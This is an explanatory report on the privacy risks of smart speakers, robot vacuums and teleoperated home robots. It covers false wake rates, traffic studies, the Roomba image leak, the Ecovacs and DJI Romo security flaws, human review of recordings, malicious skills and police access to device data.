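The one-in-a-million figure covers only wake-word detection. In 2018, Alexa gained an optional Follow-Up Mode, which kept the microphone open for five seconds after an answer (MacRumors, 2018). Some people now have this mode without choosing it, because it is on by default in Alexa+, and in January 2026 Amazon began moving some Prime members to Alexa+ without asking them first (Ticong, 2026, *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*).

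During those seconds, the software has to determine whether someone is talking to Alexa or to another person, which is much harder than matching one word. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is set so that the share of real requests it misses equals the share of other speech it wrongly accepts. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) cites an equal error rate of 5.2% for an earlier system tested on voice-controlled devices, and 6.5% for a newer one that uses a language model. The two results may not be directly comparable, but both are tens of thousands of times higher than one in a million.

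There are far fewer of these decisions, so the effect on a household is smaller than that suggests. If an Echo answers 240 requests a month and people talk to each other just after 60 of the answers, an error rate of 5.2% would add about three mistaken recordings a month, more than doubling the 2.4 from false wakes. This is only an illustration, since Amazon can set a stricter threshold and its current software may be much better. Still, a short listening window after each answer could cause as many mistaken recordings as false wakes do.

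The 5.2% system used speech recognition results to decide whether someone was addressing the device. If that recognition runs on a company's servers, the sound has already left the home by the time the software rejects it.

Researchers are still building test data for this problem. For *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (2026), Sowański and Leszczyński created 62.3 hours of artificial conversations that mix direct requests, follow-ups and speech meant for other people. The released data should make it easier to compare systems, but results on synthetic conversations don't measure the error rate in real homes.

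### Do the devices record all the time?

The microphones are on all the time, but the best evidence is that the main brands' speakers don't send audio to the companies continuously. Dubois and colleagues recorded each speaker's internet traffic for a week while it was idle, and then while it answered simple questions. In its busiest second, an idle Echo Dot sent Amazon's servers less than 9 kilobytes, compared with at least 15 when someone asked it a question. They treated anything above the midpoint, about 12 kilobytes in a second, as a sign that the speaker was sending sound.

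They then compared the traffic with the camera footage. The two methods agreed on about 95% to 98% of false wakes for the Echo Dots and on all of them for Google's Home Mini. The lights also matched Amazon's and Google's logs of recordings in at least 96% of cases. Four times a speaker lit up without a log entry, and in three of those the traffic suggested that it had sent audio. The history an owner can check may therefore be slightly incomplete, but the researchers found no significant sign of secret recording.

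Because the data was encrypted, the traffic test showed how much each speaker sent but not what was in it. The test didn't work for the HomePod, whose idle traffic had larger spikes than some of its answers caused. It also looked for spikes, so it could miss a slow, steady stream. Compressed speech can take up only 2 kilobytes a second, but sending it all day would add up to about 170 megabytes, which anyone monitoring their router could notice.

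Schönherr and colleagues controlled the software on their first-generation Echo, so they could decrypt its traffic and confirm that it sent microphone sound only when its light was on. Their analysis of traffic patterns suggested the same for the other speakers, except Xiaomi's, which seemed to upload near misses without lighting up. Dubois and colleagues also mention a bug in Google's Home Mini that made it transmit sound continuously.

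Neither experiment can rule out that a speaker turns speech into text and sends only the words. An hour of television dialogue contains about 8,000 words, or roughly 50 kilobytes of text, which would be easy to miss among a speaker's ordinary traffic. Transcribing that much speech would have been difficult for the first Echo, which used about half of its processor time to listen for the wake word. Later Echos could transcribe requests themselves, so limited hardware is no longer a good reason to dismiss the possibility. There is no evidence that any company does this, but ruling it out for current speakers would take another test like the one on the first Echo, with access to the device's software and decrypted traffic.

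## What do robot vacuums see, and who has got hold of it?

Unlike a smart speaker, a robot vacuum moves around the home, entering bedrooms and bathrooms several times a week, and many models carry a camera. Most of what the robot records only helps it steer and never leaves the machine, but outsiders have gained access to some of it. Contract workers in Venezuela posted pictures from test Roombas online, hackers accessed the camera of a family's Ecovacs vacuum in Minnesota, and a hobbyist found that his login worked on about 7,000 strangers' machines.

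### How a vacuum finds its way

The simplest robots navigate by touch. A switch behind the bumper closes when the robot hits something, and infrared sensors underneath detect drops so that it doesn't fall down the stairs. These readings reveal almost nothing about a home, because the robot doesn't record where it was when it took them.

To clean in rows, a robot has to know its position. It can estimate this by counting wheel turns and measuring its rotation with a gyroscope, but small errors add up. If it misjudges its heading by one degree, it will be 17 centimetres off course after 10 metres, and a wheel slipping on a rug adds to the error. So the software keeps checking the estimate against things that don't move, such as walls.

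Many models do this with lidar, a laser that measures distance. The laser usually spins in a small turret on top of the robot. In a common low-cost design, an image sensor sits a few centimetres to the side of the laser and picks up the spot of light where the beam lands. The nearer the wall, the further the spot shifts on the sensor:

distance = (*f* · *b*) / *x*

Here *f* is the focal length of the sensor's lens, *b* is the gap between the lens and the laser, and *x* is the shift. With a 4-millimetre lens and a 5-centimetre gap, the spot shifts by 0.2 millimetres for a wall one metre away and by 0.05 millimetres for a wall four metres away. The readings are therefore much more precise close to the robot than across a large room.

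The software then divides the floor into a grid, with squares of perhaps five centimetres, and estimates the probability *p* that something occupies each square. It stores this as a score, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so that it can add or subtract each new reading. If the sensor is right about a given square 70% of the time, each "occupied" reading adds 0.85 to the score and each "empty" reading subtracts 0.85. Starting from even odds, three "occupied" readings in a row from a sofa bring the probability to 93%, so the sofa appears on the map. If someone walking past causes one "occupied" reading and the next five are "empty", the probability drops to 3%, so the person doesn't appear.

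The robot maps the home and works out its position at the same time, because each task depends on the other. It shifts and rotates each new laser scan to find the best match with the map so far, then uses that match to estimate its position. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping.

A robot vacuum can also use a camera to work out where it is. The Roomba 980 had one on top, pointing up at an angle. Software picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a picture frame, and follows them from one image to the next as the robot moves. It calculates where the points and the robot are from the way the points shift. This method only requires storing numerical descriptions of the points, not the pictures.

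A phone cable is too low for a laser turret to detect, so newer models have a front camera, often with an extra depth sensor, and a neural network that identifies objects such as shoes or pet mess. The Romo 2 range from DJI, a Chinese drone maker that also sells vacuums, adds a built-in light that reveals dirt and obstacles in dark rooms, according to Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*.

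Once trained, such a network can run on the robot without a connection. But to train it, a company needs many thousands of photographs of real, cluttered homes, and people have to look at them and mark the objects they show.

### What stays on the robot

Makers differ, but a typical camera-equipped vacuum handles its data roughly like this:

| Data | What the robot uses it for | Why it may leave the robot |
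|---|---|---|
| Bumper and wheel readings | Steering | Fault reports |
| Floor map | Planning a route | The phone app displays it |
| Navigation images | Finding its position | Usually no need |
| Obstacle photos | Recognising objects | The owner reviews or shares them |
| Live video and sound | Nothing | The owner looks in from a phone |

The map is the data most likely to leave the home during ordinary use. A map of an 80-square-metre flat, divided into five-centimetre squares, has 32,000 squares. At one byte per square, that is about 32 kilobytes, less than most photographs, so someone monitoring their router for unusual traffic would hardly notice the upload.

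A company's policy may allow it to collect much more than the robot needs. In *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024), Schneier drew attention to the privacy policy of Ecovacs, the Chinese maker of the Deebot. Ecovacs reserved the right to collect maps, voice recordings, photos and videos for research, and to keep using recordings and pictures that customers had deleted in the app. The company said it took AI training data from customers who had joined its product improvement programme.

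DJI gives owners more control. According to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, they can delete footage at any time or have it deleted automatically every 14 days, and they can turn off obstacle photos.

### What a floor map reveals

A robot vacuum's map shows how big a home is and how its rooms connect, and if the owner has named the rooms, it shows which one is the nursery. If the map includes furniture, someone could use it to estimate how many people sleep there. Maps made over time show changes, such as a new cot or a spare room that has become an office. Many people run the vacuum while they are out, so the log of cleaning times can suggest when the home is empty.

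An outline of a home's rooms is not very sensitive alone, since estate agents publish floor plans of homes for sale. It becomes sensitive when someone can combine it with a name or address and a daily routine, and the vacuum's maker usually has all of these in the owner's account.

Buying a vacuum without a camera avoids the risk of leaked pictures, but lidar can pick up sound as well as walls. Mozilla's *Ecovacs Deebot* (2021), a review in the foundation's privacy guide, warned that researchers had used a vacuum's lidar to eavesdrop on conversations. In that 2020 experiment, a team from Singapore and Maryland aimed the laser of a Xiaomi Roborock at objects near a loudspeaker. Sound makes the objects vibrate slightly, which changes the light they reflect. The team's software identified spoken digits from these changes with about 91% accuracy. Transcribing a conversation would be much harder,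 and an attacker must first take over the robot, so an ordinary microphone is a much greater risk to a household.

### How pictures from test Roombas reached Facebook

The best-known leak from robot vacuums did not involve hacking. In December 2022, *MIT Technology Review* revealed that screenshots from Roomba test models had appeared in online groups, including one of a woman sitting on the toilet. Corbett (2026), in *Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy*, concentrates instead on the danger of hackers.

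The reporter, Eileen Guo, described how the pictures got out in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023). iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, had placed development robots in the homes of employees and volunteers in North America, Europe and Asia. The robots sent footage to iRobot's servers, and iRobot passed images to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies training data. Scale hired gig workers to label the objects in the images. Some of the workers on a 2020 project were in Venezuela, and they posted screenshots in Facebook and Discord groups, mostly to ask one another what the unfamiliar objects in foreign homes were. Someone then gave 15 of the images to the magazine.

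One image showed the face of a boy aged about eight or nine. The picture of the woman on the toilet had a note telling labellers not to tag it because it was there only for context. Nobody had removed it from the batch, even though iRobot didn't need it labelled.

iRobot confirmed that the images were its own. It said they came from modified robots with a sticker warning of video recording, and that the people in those homes had signed consent agreements. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, argued that the company had to collect such images to teach its robots to recognise objects. iRobot told the people in the 15 images about the leak and ended its contract with Scale. It did not answer Guo's questions about how it would prevent another one.

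*Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) reports that nearly a dozen people who tested Roombas between 2019 and 2022 then contacted the magazine to dispute that they had agreed to this. Six of them independently supplied similar versions of a 1,300-word agreement. It let iRobot use testers' video and images for "machine learning and object detection", and iRobot promised to vet outside companies and bind them to confidentiality. None of the forms that testers shared stated that other people would look at the images.

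An iRobot spokesman replied that tests involving image labelling had their own terms, and that these testers might not have been part of the project in question. iRobot refused to share the agreements for the 15 images, so it is unclear what the people in them had signed. There is stronger evidence that many testers didn't understand the process. Several knew that the robot was filming but assumed that only iRobot staff would look, and only when something went wrong. One tester, an engineer called Greg, expected software to do most of the work and people to handle the exceptions.

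Igor, who works in IT for a bank, knew that people would tag the videos and thought iRobot had disclosed this responsibly. He still objected to a system that let a contractor export the images. His complaint matters more than the wording of the consent forms, because people who fully agree to have their images labelled have not agreed to have them published.

iRobot called the participants "paid data collectors". Testers told the magazine they received gift cards worth $30 to $120 for running the robot several times a week over several weeks. The company's terms encouraged participants to remove anything sensitive, including children, from the robot's path.

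iRobot said the Roombas it sells to the public do not have the modifications for collecting data, and Guo found no sign that the company had used customers' images for this project. iRobot also said that the retail j Series immediately deletes any image in which it detects a person. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on the detection working. The robot could miss a person half hidden behind a door and keep the image.

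The leak also shows the limits of product testing. Mozilla had recommended iRobot for years, and in 2022 it hired a security firm to examine a Roomba i3, according to its *iRobot Roombas*. The firm found no problems, but the i3 has no camera, and no laboratory test of a robot would have covered a labelling contractor in another country. iRobot had shared more than two million images with Scale, according to the original investigation, quoted in beSpacific's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*. The 15 known images are a tiny share of those, but they are known only because somebody chose to pass them on.

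### The Ecovacs intrusions

In May 2024, strangers took control of at least three Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in the United States within a week, Australia's ABC reported that October. The robots were in Minnesota, Texas and California, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*.

Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television when his Deebot robot vacuum began making sounds like a broken radio signal. According to heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers*, he opened the app and saw that someone else was using the live camera and remote control. He reset his password, restarted the robot and sat down again with his wife and 13-year-old son. Almost at once, the robot started moving again and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker. In Los Angeles, another Deebot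 chased a family's dog.

Ecovacs attributed the intrusions to credential stuffing, in which attackers try usernames and passwords leaked from other websites. In a statement quoted by Deccan Herald, the company said an internal investigation had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems. Credential stuffing is plausible because many people reuse passwords, but a stolen password should not have been enough to open the camera, which also required a four-digit PIN.

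Security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had already shown in December 2023 that the PIN gave little protection. Only the phone app checked it, not the robot or Ecovacs's servers, so anyone with the technical skill to bypass the app could skip the check. Credential stuffing also doesn't explain why a new password didn't keep the intruder out of Swenson's robot. Perhaps the servers left existing sessions open after a password change, a common mistake in online services.

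The robots' Bluetooth connection also had a flaw that, according to heise online, could let an attacker control a robot from up to 100 metres away.

Ecovacs was slow to fix the PIN problem. It told ABC that it had done so, but Giese replied that the fix was inadequate, and he seems to have been right. In ECOVACS's *Insufficient PIN Validation for Live Video Feed Access in App* (2024), dated 17 December, the company acknowledged the flaw, thanked the two researchers and announced a fix that moved the check to its servers. That was about a year after their talk and seven months after the intrusions. Swenson said that when he first complained, customer service didn't believe him, kept asking for video and never mentioned the PIN problem.

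The PIN check was one of nine weaknesses listed in *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025), an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The advisory warned that an attacker within Bluetooth range or with suitable network access could sometimes take complete control of a robot. Some of the flaws gave access to cameras and microphones. Ecovacs had fixed four of the nine, including the PIN check, but CISA listed no fix for the other five, one of which concerned how the robots assign permissions. Giese, Luedtke and a third researcher later reported more flaws. Ecovacs sent updates for these to all affected devices, according to CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*.

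Swenson told ABC that he was almost glad the intruders had announced themselves, because they could have watched his family in silence. The three known cases are a minimum, because anyone watched by a quiet intruder would have had nothing to report.

### One owner's login and 7,000 vacuums

The Ecovacs intruders got into individual accounts, but in February 2026 a much simpler mistake exposed almost a whole product line. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller. Fortune (2026) reported that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved he owned his robot. The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could open live cameras, turn on microphones and produce floor plans of strangers' homes.

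Before answering a request, a server that handles many customers' robots should check that the request comes from a real customer and that this customer has permission to use that particular robot. DJI's servers made only the first check, so any customer could access any other customer's robot.

Encryption did not help. When DJI launched the Romo, it promised to encrypt video during transmission and to require two-factor authentication the first time someone used the camera. Encryption in transit stops people from reading data on its way to the server, but it offers no protection if the server then gives the data to the wrong person. With end-to-end encryption, only the owner's devices can unscramble the data, so the same mistake would expose much less. On its current privacy page, DJI promises end-to-end encryption but does not explain whether it covers maps as well as video.

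DJI and Azdoufal gave different accounts of the discovery. DJI wrote in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had found the fault itself in late January, during a routine review, and that two independent researchers reported it afterwards. The company said it had fully fixed the fault and owners didn't need to do anything. It also said the activity it observed was "primarily related to security researchers' testing" and that it had found no evidence of misuse.

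Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, a technology news site, which contacted DJI, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the issue, but around the same time Azdoufal showed the site's reporter that he could still reach thousands of robots. TechRadar reported that DJI was still patching when the story came out. DJI may have found the fault in January and then fixed it incompletely, so both accounts could be partly true. But its first assurance was premature, which makes "no evidence of misuse" less reassuring. The word "primarily" also leaves open the possibility that some visitors weren't researchers.

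Other problems remained after the main repair. The Verge reported that owners could still open their own Romo's video without its PIN, and withheld the details of a more serious flaw to give DJI time to fix it. In March DJI promised Azdoufal a $30,000 reward, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026). DJI now says all of its updates are in place.

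The Romo already had several security certificates when Azdoufal connected his controller. DJI lists approval under a European standard for connected consumer products, certification under EU radio equipment rules, and the highest rating from the testing company UL Solutions, all dated 2025. These assessments may well have been sound within their scope, but the missing check was on DJI's servers. In 2026 the German testing company TÜV SÜD examined the newer Romo P2 and its app and reported no problems of medium or higher severity, but DJI's description of that test doesn't mention the servers.

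Not sending the data at all is a more dependable protection. DJI has promised a Local Data Mode for the fourth quarter of 2026, which will cut the app's internet connection and keep photos, video and maps off its servers. DJI's privacy page lists it as "coming soon". Owners who turn it on will presumably be unable to check on their pets while away from home. Engadget suggested that DJI might also hope to win an exemption from a new American ban on foreign-made robots. The ban covers future vacuums but not current models (Schenck, 2026, *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners*).

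### What happens to the maps when the maker is sold

A household that buys a robot vacuum has no say in who later owns the company that made it. iRobot's owners have tried to sell the company twice since 2022, and succeeded the second time.

In 2017 iRobot explored sharing its customers' home maps with other manufacturers to improve home automation, according to CE Pro's *iRobot Bankruptcy Sees Ownership of Robotics Pioneer Handed Over to Supplier*. When Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion, privacy groups worried that Amazon would add floor plans to the data it already had from shopping and Alexa. Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive, promised that the company "does not – and will not – sell customers' personal information", but this did not prevent a sale of the company that held the data.

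In January 2024, Amazon dropped its deal to buy iRobot after the European Union objected, and paid iRobot a $94 million termination fee (WBUR, 2025). The EU was concerned about competition among vacuum makers that sell through Amazon. Without that concern, it might have let Amazon acquire iRobot's maps of customers' homes.

iRobot then ran out of money. Its value fell from $3.56 billion in 2021 to about $140 million, although it still had 42% of the American market, according to Fortune (2025). Since the bankruptcy, Picea, its main manufacturer and lender, has owned all of it, TechRadar's *The iRobot takeover is complete* reports. Because Picea took over the company as a whole, iRobot did not need to transfer a single customer record to a new holder. The data stayed where it was, and the control of iRobot passed to a Chinese company.

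iRobot's answer is a new subsidiary, iRobot Safe, based in the United States and responsible for protecting American customers' data. Android Authority's *What to expect next for your Roomba (and its data)* (2026) describes it as US-controlled. The Robot Report quotes iRobot as promising legal and governance safeguards for customers elsewhere too. This is better than a bare promise, because a separate company can have its own directors and its own access rules. But it belongs to a group that Picea owns, so the protection depends on those rules being strict and on somebody outside the group checking them. The law firm McCarter & English advised clients to watch whether iRobot's handling of data stays consistent with its earlier privacy notices, and also pointed out that staff changes can weaken security.

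Several American states give residents the right to have a company delete their data. Owners who dislike the change can use that right, or delete their map and account themselves, and keep using the robot. iRobot's robots still run without the app or the cloud, though they lose features such as scheduling from a phone. If someone sold their Roomba years ago and forgot about the account, their old map may still be stored there.

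### Robots that people steer from elsewhere

Some humanoid home robots need a stranger to look through their cameras, which would be a failure of the system in a robot vacuum. The best-known is 1X Technologies' NEO, a soft-bodied robot that is 5 feet 6 inches tall, runs for four hours on a charge and costs $20,000, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026).

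When 1X opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, the robot could not yet do its advertised chores alone. DroneXL (2025) reported that a remote operator, watching through the robot's cameras, had to control it for every task. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that buyers in the first round must agree to let company employees wearing virtual reality headsets see into their homes and steer the robot. 1X uses these sessions partly as training data, so that the robot can later work by itself. "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product," said Bernt Børnich, the company's chief executive.

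This is the same deal iRobot offered its testers, except that the people in the home are paying customers. 1X is more open about it than iRobot was, because its contract makes clear that a person will be watching. 1X says owners will be able to approve each session, mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people in the operator's view. Blurring, like iRobot's deletion of images of people, works only when the software detects the person. A live operator also sees much more than a labeller, who gets single images without an address. An operator may spend an hour in one family's kitchen, seeing the dishes and the post on the counter and hearing the conversation.

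A fault like the one at DJI would also be more serious in a humanoid robot. An intruder could use the robot's hands to open a drawer or possibly the front door, as well as looking, listening and frightening pets, which is already possible through a vacuum.

Few homes face this risk yet. In August 2026, OODA Loop carried a report that 1X planned to deliver NEO by December and have its experts help remotely, at scheduled times, with tasks the robot couldn't manage. Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile from an investment firm's research arm, says the first deliveries to consumers have already begun. Both could be right if 1X has started with a handful of customers. 1X had not said which chores NEO would do by itself at launch, so a buyer could not tell how many hours a week an employee would be looking around the house.

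## Who besides the owner can hear or obtain the recordings?

1X tells people who buy its NEO robot that an employee will sometimes look through the robot's cameras. Smart-speaker owners got no comparable notice until 2019, when reporters found that thousands of people were listening to clips from voice assistants. Recordings can also reach the companies that make add-on programs, strangers who get them by mistake, and the police.

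### Human review

In April 2019, Bloomberg broke the story that Amazon had people listening to Alexa recordings. Its report, reprinted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019), relied on seven people who had worked on Alexa's review programme in places such as Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. Reviewers transcribed clips and marked what the speaker had meant so that engineers could correct the software. One man in Boston labelled requests containing "Taylor Swift" as referring to the singer. Two workers in Bucharest said a reviewer could get through 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, or about one every 32 seconds.

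Most of the work was dull, but reviewers also heard a child screaming for help, and two of them believed they had heard a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings, but two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance, they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere. An Amazon spokesman said reviewers had no direct access to information that could identify the person or account, but a screenshot seen by Bloomberg showed that each clip came with the user's first name, an account number and the device's serial number. A reviewer couldn't get a street address from these details, but Amazon presumably could have used them to find the home of someone in danger.

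In July, VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* described how someone working for a Google subcontractor let the Belgian broadcaster hear more than a thousand clips from Google's speakers and phone app. Google had replaced user names with serial numbers, but the reporters heard enough addresses to find some of the people recorded. A couple in Waasmunster recognised their son and grandchild. Reviewers also had to look up the spelling of any unfamiliar name or business on Google or Facebook, and often worked out who was talking. One reviewer had transcribed a clip of a woman in clear distress. He had specific instructions for passwords and account numbers, but no clear ones for a recording like this one.

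Google admitted that a partner had leaked the recordings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Privacy fail* (2019). As with the Roomba pictures that labellers posted online, no hacker was involved.

Later that month, a whistleblower told The Guardian that Apple's contractors regularly overheard conversations about doctors' appointments, drug deals and couples having sex, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). A sound such as a zip could set Siri off. Some recordings came with contacts, location and app data, according to Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019). An Apple white paper had described the recordings as free of personally identifiable information. Even if they didn't include the user's name, a location and a few contacts can be enough to identify someone.

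The companies said they reviewed only a small share of recordings. *Are Alexa and Google Assistant spying on us?*, Trebilcock's investigation for the British consumer group Which?, reports Google's figure as about 0.2% and Amazon's as "a small fraction of one percent". Apple put its share below 0.2%. A home that makes 240 recordings a month, the rate implied by the evidence in the Washington lawsuit, makes nearly 2,900 a year. At 0.2%, reviewers would hear about six of them.

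Those six might not be typical. In the VRT NWS sample, 153 clips, or about 15%, came from conversations in which nobody had said "OK Google". In the Washington evidence, false wakes were about 1% of Alexa recordings. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different companies and the Google worker may have picked out striking clips. But there is good reason to expect a gap, because Google sent reviewers commands that its software had trouble interpreting, and stray conversation is hard to interpret as a command. Private talk was therefore probably more likely to reach a reviewer than a request for the weather.

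All three companies changed their rules within months. Apple stopped the programme and apologised in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), where it promised to keep no audio by default, to review recordings only from people who opted in, and to let only its own employees listen. Google also halted review and later resumed it for users who opted in, according to Android Central's *Humans can review your Google assistant recordings again*. Amazon changed the least. Business Standard reported that the company added a way to opt out and, for the first time, a notice in the Alexa app that people might review recordings.

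The main difference between the companies remains. These are the rules for an adult user in late 2026:

| Company | Can people review the audio? | Can people review the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, a very small sample, unless the user opts out | Yes |
| Google | Only if the user separately agrees | Yes, after steps to remove identifying details |
| Apple | Only if the user opts in, and only Apple employees | Yes, a small sample |

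Reviewers now also check the assistant's answers. Amazon gives the example of a person judging whether Alexa's answer about a news event was accurate and "properly personalized", which may require seeing some of what Alexa knows about the customer. Amazon says its setting for managing review covers voice recordings, but doesn't mention transcripts or typed requests. Google advises people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This is easier to do with a chatbot on a phone than in a kitchen where the speaker can wake by mistake.

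Google also seems to have changed how it treats accidental recordings. In 2020 it told Which? that it deleted the data whenever it detected an unintended activation. It now says that it uses transcripts of such recordings to reduce unintended activations for everyone. Google may still delete the audio.

### Skills and other connected services

A skill's developer can get the text of a request and other details the skill needs, such as a postcode for a weather forecast. If a request doesn't name a skill, Amazon may send its content to several skills and then open the one that seems best able to answer, so the request can reach developers the user didn't choose.

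When someone uses a skill, Alexa+ can share their earlier conversations with its developer as well as the request itself. In Amazon's example, someone asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, and Alexa shares their earlier conversations about snorkelling gear and beach destinations. This helps tailor the playlist, but the person said those things to Alexa for another purpose. Deleting the conversation from their Amazon account doesn't delete the developer's copy.

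Google shares personal information with partners, such as energy or insurance companies, when a user joins one of their programmes and gives permission. The partner's own privacy policy then applies.

Amazon checks skills before publishing them, but researchers have repeatedly got harmful ones through. In 2019 Security Research Labs, a Berlin company, showed how a skill could turn a speaker into a listening device. It built harmless-looking apps, such as a horoscope reader, for Alexa and Google's assistant, then changed the code after Amazon and Google had approved them. The new version said goodbye as if it had closed, then gave the speaker a string of characters it could not pronounce. The speaker stayed silent with its microphone open, and the researchers received text of what people nearby said next. Amazon and Google removed the apps and said they were tightening their checks.

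The trick worked because a skill's code usually runs on the developer's own server, where the developer can change it at any time. Two later studies found that the problem went beyond this one attack. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng and colleagues at Clemson University submitted 234 skills that deliberately broke Amazon's rules, and Amazon approved all of them. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch and colleagues, 2021) found that a developer could publish under a well-known company's name, and that nearly a quarter of the skills requesting sensitive data did not fully explain those requests in their privacy policies.

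These studies tested Amazon's vetting and do not show that many developers abuse it. They predate Alexa+, and Amazon may check skills better now. But the tests have become more important because a skill can now receive details from earlier conversations, so a bad developer would learn more from each customer than the researchers could.

### Recordings that reached the wrong person

In May 2018 a man in Seattle phoned his boss in Portland, Oregon, to warn him that his Echo was sending out recordings. The man had received a clip of his boss and his boss's wife talking about wooden floors. Amazon said the Echo had woken to a word that sounded like "Alexa" and then misheard part of the conversation as "send message". Alexa asked aloud who should get it, matched something the couple said to a name in their contacts, and misheard another word as confirmation. Several mishearings in a row are very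 unlikely in any one home, but with many millions of speakers in use, they will happen in some homes.

A larger mistake came to light in December 2018, when the German computer magazine *c't* reported that Amazon had sent a customer about 1,700 voice recordings that belonged to a stranger. The customer, who had never used Alexa, had requested his own personal data under European privacy law. The magazine's reporters listened to the recordings and identified the man from first names, requests for local weather and social media. He first heard about the mix-up from them. Amazon blamed an employee's error and called it an isolated case.

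A file like this is much more revealing than the clips that reviewers hear, because it puts one person's requests in order. The file that one Which? volunteer obtained from Amazon about herself contained every transcript and recording, her settings, the names of her connected devices and a history of how she had used them. Staff might mishandle requests for these files, as two volunteers in the same investigation phoned Amazon and reached staff who didn't seem to know what a data request was.

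Connected services can also mix up customers. In January 2020 a man who had linked his Xiaomi security camera to a Google smart display saw still pictures from other people's homes, including one of a sleeping baby. Google cut off Xiaomi's devices while Xiaomi fixed the fault. Nobody outside the companies knows how often such mistakes happen. A household can limit what a mistake exposes by setting its recordings to delete automatically, because Amazon can't send a stranger recordings it has deleted.

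### How police get speaker data in the United States

American police normally need a warrant to search a home, and a judge grants one only if they show probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. But Alexa recordings are on Amazon's servers, and under the third-party doctrine, American courts have long allowed the government to collect, without a warrant, much of what people give to companies. The Marshall Project (2018) reported that some analysts therefore thought the constitutional protection of the home did not extend to smart-home data. A month later, in *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine by requiring a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records. The ruling did not deal with smart speakers.

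In practice, police get a warrant for recordings because Amazon insists on one and the Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, generally requires one for the content of stored communications. A subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval, is enough for basic account details such as a name and address.

A typical police request starts with a letter telling the company to preserve the data it has, so that nothing more is deleted while detectives prepare a warrant application. They then give a judge a sworn statement explaining the crime and why the account is likely to hold evidence. If the judge approves the warrant, it goes to the company's legal department, so police don't have to enter the house. The company can comply or ask the court to narrow the warrant. The owner may not learn about the search for months, because a judge can order the company to keep it secret.

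A company may give data to police without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The Star's *Amazon handed Ring footage to US police without user consent* (2022) reports that Amazon told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that it had done this 11 times that year with video from its Ring doorbells.

Published figures don't show how often police ask for speaker recordings. Amazon received 1,841 subpoenas, 440 search warrants and 114 other court orders in one six-month period of 2019, according to Input, but it did not separate requests for Echo data from those about Kindles or shopping. Subpoenas and search warrants rose by 23% in the first half of 2020 compared with a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *Amazon Says Law Enforcement Requests For Customer Data Soared* (2020). Even if all 440 warrants in the 2019 period had concerned Alexa,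 the annual rate would be fewer than one for every 100,000 Alexa devices that Amazon had sold by then.

Apple has published figures up to December 2025 but does not count requests for Siri data separately either. Police would probably get less from Siri, since Apple couldn't easily find a named suspect's transcripts.

### What the data have proved in court

In the best-known American case, Victor Collins died in the hot tub of his friend James Bates in Bentonville, Arkansas, in November 2015. Prosecutors charged Bates with murder and sought recordings from his Echo. Amazon gave them account details but fought the demand for audio, arguing that free-speech protections covered requests to Alexa and its answers. The court never ruled on that argument because Bates agreed in 2017 to let Amazon hand over the recordings.

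Prosecutors dropped the murder charge later that year, according to The Ambient's *Ok Google, whodunnit?*. They said the evidence supported more than one reasonable explanation, so the recordings evidently did not prove that Bates was guilty. The recordings may have helped him by containing nothing incriminating, but the decision didn't establish that. His smart water meter had mattered more to the prosecution. It showed heavy use in the early hours, which police took as a sign that someone had hosed down the patio. The defence argued that the meter's clock was wrong.

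After Daniel White killed his wife, Angie, at their home in Swansea, Wales, in 2020, prosecutors used recordings of the time-stamped commands he had given Alexa that night, in which he sounded out of breath, to help reconstruct what had happened. The recordings supported an account that already had plenty of other evidence behind it. White pleaded guilty to murder, so no jury had to weigh them.

Privacy International, a British campaign group, expects data from connected devices to support or contradict other evidence more often than to decide a case alone. *Policing the smart home* (Urquhart, Miranda and Podoletz, 2022) also discusses how hard it can be for police to interpret the traces these devices leave. A log may show that a bedroom light went on at 2 a.m., for example, but not whether a person, a timer or a false wake turned it on. Even a clear recording starts just before the wake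 word, so it may miss the events leading up to that moment.

*Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) describes a man in Taiwan who suspected his wife of having an affair. He opened their robot vacuum's app to talk to her, saw her with another man through the live camera, and recorded the video. He used it to win about $16,000 in damages from the two of them, but the Taoyuan District Court then sentenced him to five months in jail and fined him about $4,700 for recording private activity without consent.

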